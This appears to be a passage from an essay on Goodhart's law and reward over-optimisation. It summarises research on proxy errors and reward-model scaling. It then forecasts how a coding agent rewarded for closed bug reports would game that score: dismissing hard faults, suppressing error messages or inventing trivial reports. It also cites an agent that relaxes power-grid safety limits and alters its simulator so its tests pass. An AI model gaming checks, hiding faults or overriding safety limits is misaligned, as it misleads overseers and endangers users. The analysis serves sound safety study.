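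Errors that depend on the true value can cause selection to favour mediocre options, even when the errors are light-tailed. Suppose an examiner marks the best and worst essays exactly but sometimes marks mediocre ones far too high or far too low. The marks are fair on average, but in a large enough class the top marks will go to mediocre essays. Kwa and colleagues give a mathematical version of this example.

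Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence between a proxy's error and the true value more generally. When scores are normally distributed, the proxy gradually stops distinguishing between the very best candidates, but choosing by it can still raise the true value, a case they call "benign". In another of their examples, large errors tend to accompany low values, and choosing by the proxy drives the true value to its minimum. Lighter tails make the value fall faster in that example, unlike when error and value are independent.

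#### Features that the score leaves out

Outcomes that people value little often score highly because the score leaves out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Because attention and space are limited, the example caps the sum of the squares of these four amounts at 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

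Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. At first, shifting resources towards the rewarded features, revenue and quality, raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. But the reward keeps rising past that point. With revenue and quality at 7 and the other two at 1, the total is back to 16. The reward is highest when diversity and well-being have fallen to 0, and the total is then only 14.1.

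Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed reward that omits something people care about eventually leaves them worse off than at the start. The proof requires that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that the omitted feature can fall low enough. The loss is limited in the example because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below 0. The total can fall without limit if an omitted feature can.

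They also give two ways to avoid the loss. The system can leave the omitted features unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or people can keep revising the reward to cover whatever matters most to them at the time. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. In the example, people would have to revise the reward by the time all four features reach 5.

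#### Measured over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this kind of decline. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then used the smaller models' scores either to select a language model's answers or to train the language model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

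Gao and colleagues found that, for the method of generating several answers and keeping the best, the large model's score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They arrived at this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

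If independent, normally distributed errors had been the only problem, the large model's score would have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors also tended to have features that people dislike. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more training data delayed or reduced the decline. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour worked no better than stopping training earlier, though this may depend on the settings.

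*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain.

But an imperfect reward does not always cause a decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every answer's score makes the scores inaccurate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so selection works as well as before. It cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the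 researchers adjusted how strongly they selected to avoid the decline, and got better results than from always taking the highest-scoring answer.

Errors in how a reward ranks the best answers do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared rewards that reversed the order of the best answers with rewards that reversed the order of the worst. Errors among the best answers had little effect under weak optimisation, but made quality collapse under stronger optimisation. A forecaster can therefore learn more from a reward's accuracy on the answers it rates most highly than from its average accuracy.

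Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much the peak rises with more data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The best quality they could reach rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40% when the data increase 500-fold. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply returns that diminish quickly. They compare the whole procedure to picking the best of many normally distributed options from noisy comparisons, which is close to the correlation model. They fitted their formula to the peaks, so it does not conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues found beyond the peak.

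The decline can also begin almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used an imperfect reward to train a model to answer legal questions. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, the reward rose while accuracy on a small test fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, 141 of 320 test answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

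### An agent that closes bug reports

Suppose a software company trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning on its customers' bug reports. The agent earns a point for each report it marks as closed that nobody reopens within a week. It can edit code, run tests and change a report's status. Its manager wants reliable software and expects the agent to fix the bugs, as a conscientious programmer would.

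The selection criterion is whether a report stays closed for a week. Closing reports is normally a means to reliable software, but here the company rewards only the means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that rewarding a means even slightly can be enough for an agent to pursue it and neglect the end.

The agent can satisfy the criterion in several ways:

- Repair the fault.
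- Suppress the error message and leave the fault in place.
- Remove the feature that contains the fault.
- Mark the report as a duplicate or the behaviour as intended.
- Ask the customer for more details and close the report when no answer comes.

Programmers do all of these things, sometimes for good reasons, so a model trained on their records can probably do them too. If the agent can also file reports, it could invent trivial faults and close them.

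Human preferences affect the outcome through customers who reopen reports, any colleagues who review the agent's changes, the program's existing tests, and the model's earlier training. Customers have less influence than it seems, because those who have given up on the product will not reopen their reports, and the company would count those reports as successes.

The formula that Shapira and colleagues used for flattery gives a rough idea of what training would do. Suppose all the reports describe real faults, and before training the agent attempts a repair 90% of the time and dismisses the report the other 10%. On hard faults, 60% of repairs earn the point, but 95% of dismissals do, because few customers object. Moderately strong training (β = 5) raises the share of hard faults dismissed from 10% to 39%, and stronger training (β = 10) raises it to 79%. On easy faults, where 95% of repairs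 also earn the point, the share dismissed stays at 10%. If customers reopen most of the dismissed reports on hard faults, so that only 40% of those dismissals earn the point, the stronger training reduces the share of hard faults dismissed to about 1%.

This calculation treats repairing and dismissing as fixed options, but training might also make the agent better at repairs, which would reduce the advantage of dismissing faults. The exact percentages therefore mean little. The contrast between easy and hard faults should still hold as long as dismissing a hard fault earns the point more reliably than trying to repair it.

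The agent will probably close more reports, repairing most of the easy faults and dismissing many hard ones whose customers rarely come back. The manager would be right about the easy faults. A forecast of serious harm would need evidence that the agent can reach something dangerous. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. It relaxes the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent handling bug reports would have no such opportunity at most companies, but it might at a power company.

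Several observations would change the forecast:

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| The company only measures the agent by this score and does not train it on it | Dismissals stay near their original rate, unless the company picks between versions by the score |
| The agent loses points when an auditor finds an unrepaired fault | Fewer dismissals, if the auditor checks the code and not just the report |
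| Given faults that it cannot repair, this model admits failure | Fewer dismissals, at least early in training |
| Agents can see one another's accepted dismissals | Dismissals spread, possibly to easy faults |
| New reports fall sharply but customers' complaints by telephone do not | The agent is probably hiding errors |

The company can make the third observation before training starts, by planting faults that it knows the agent cannot repair. The result would be a less reliable guide to the agent's behaviour after months of training on the score, so the company should repeat the test with new faults. If dismissals increase, it could stop awarding points for closing a report without a repair, unless a colleague approves the closure. The agent would then have more reason to suppress error messages, and the company would have to base its next forecast on the new criterion.
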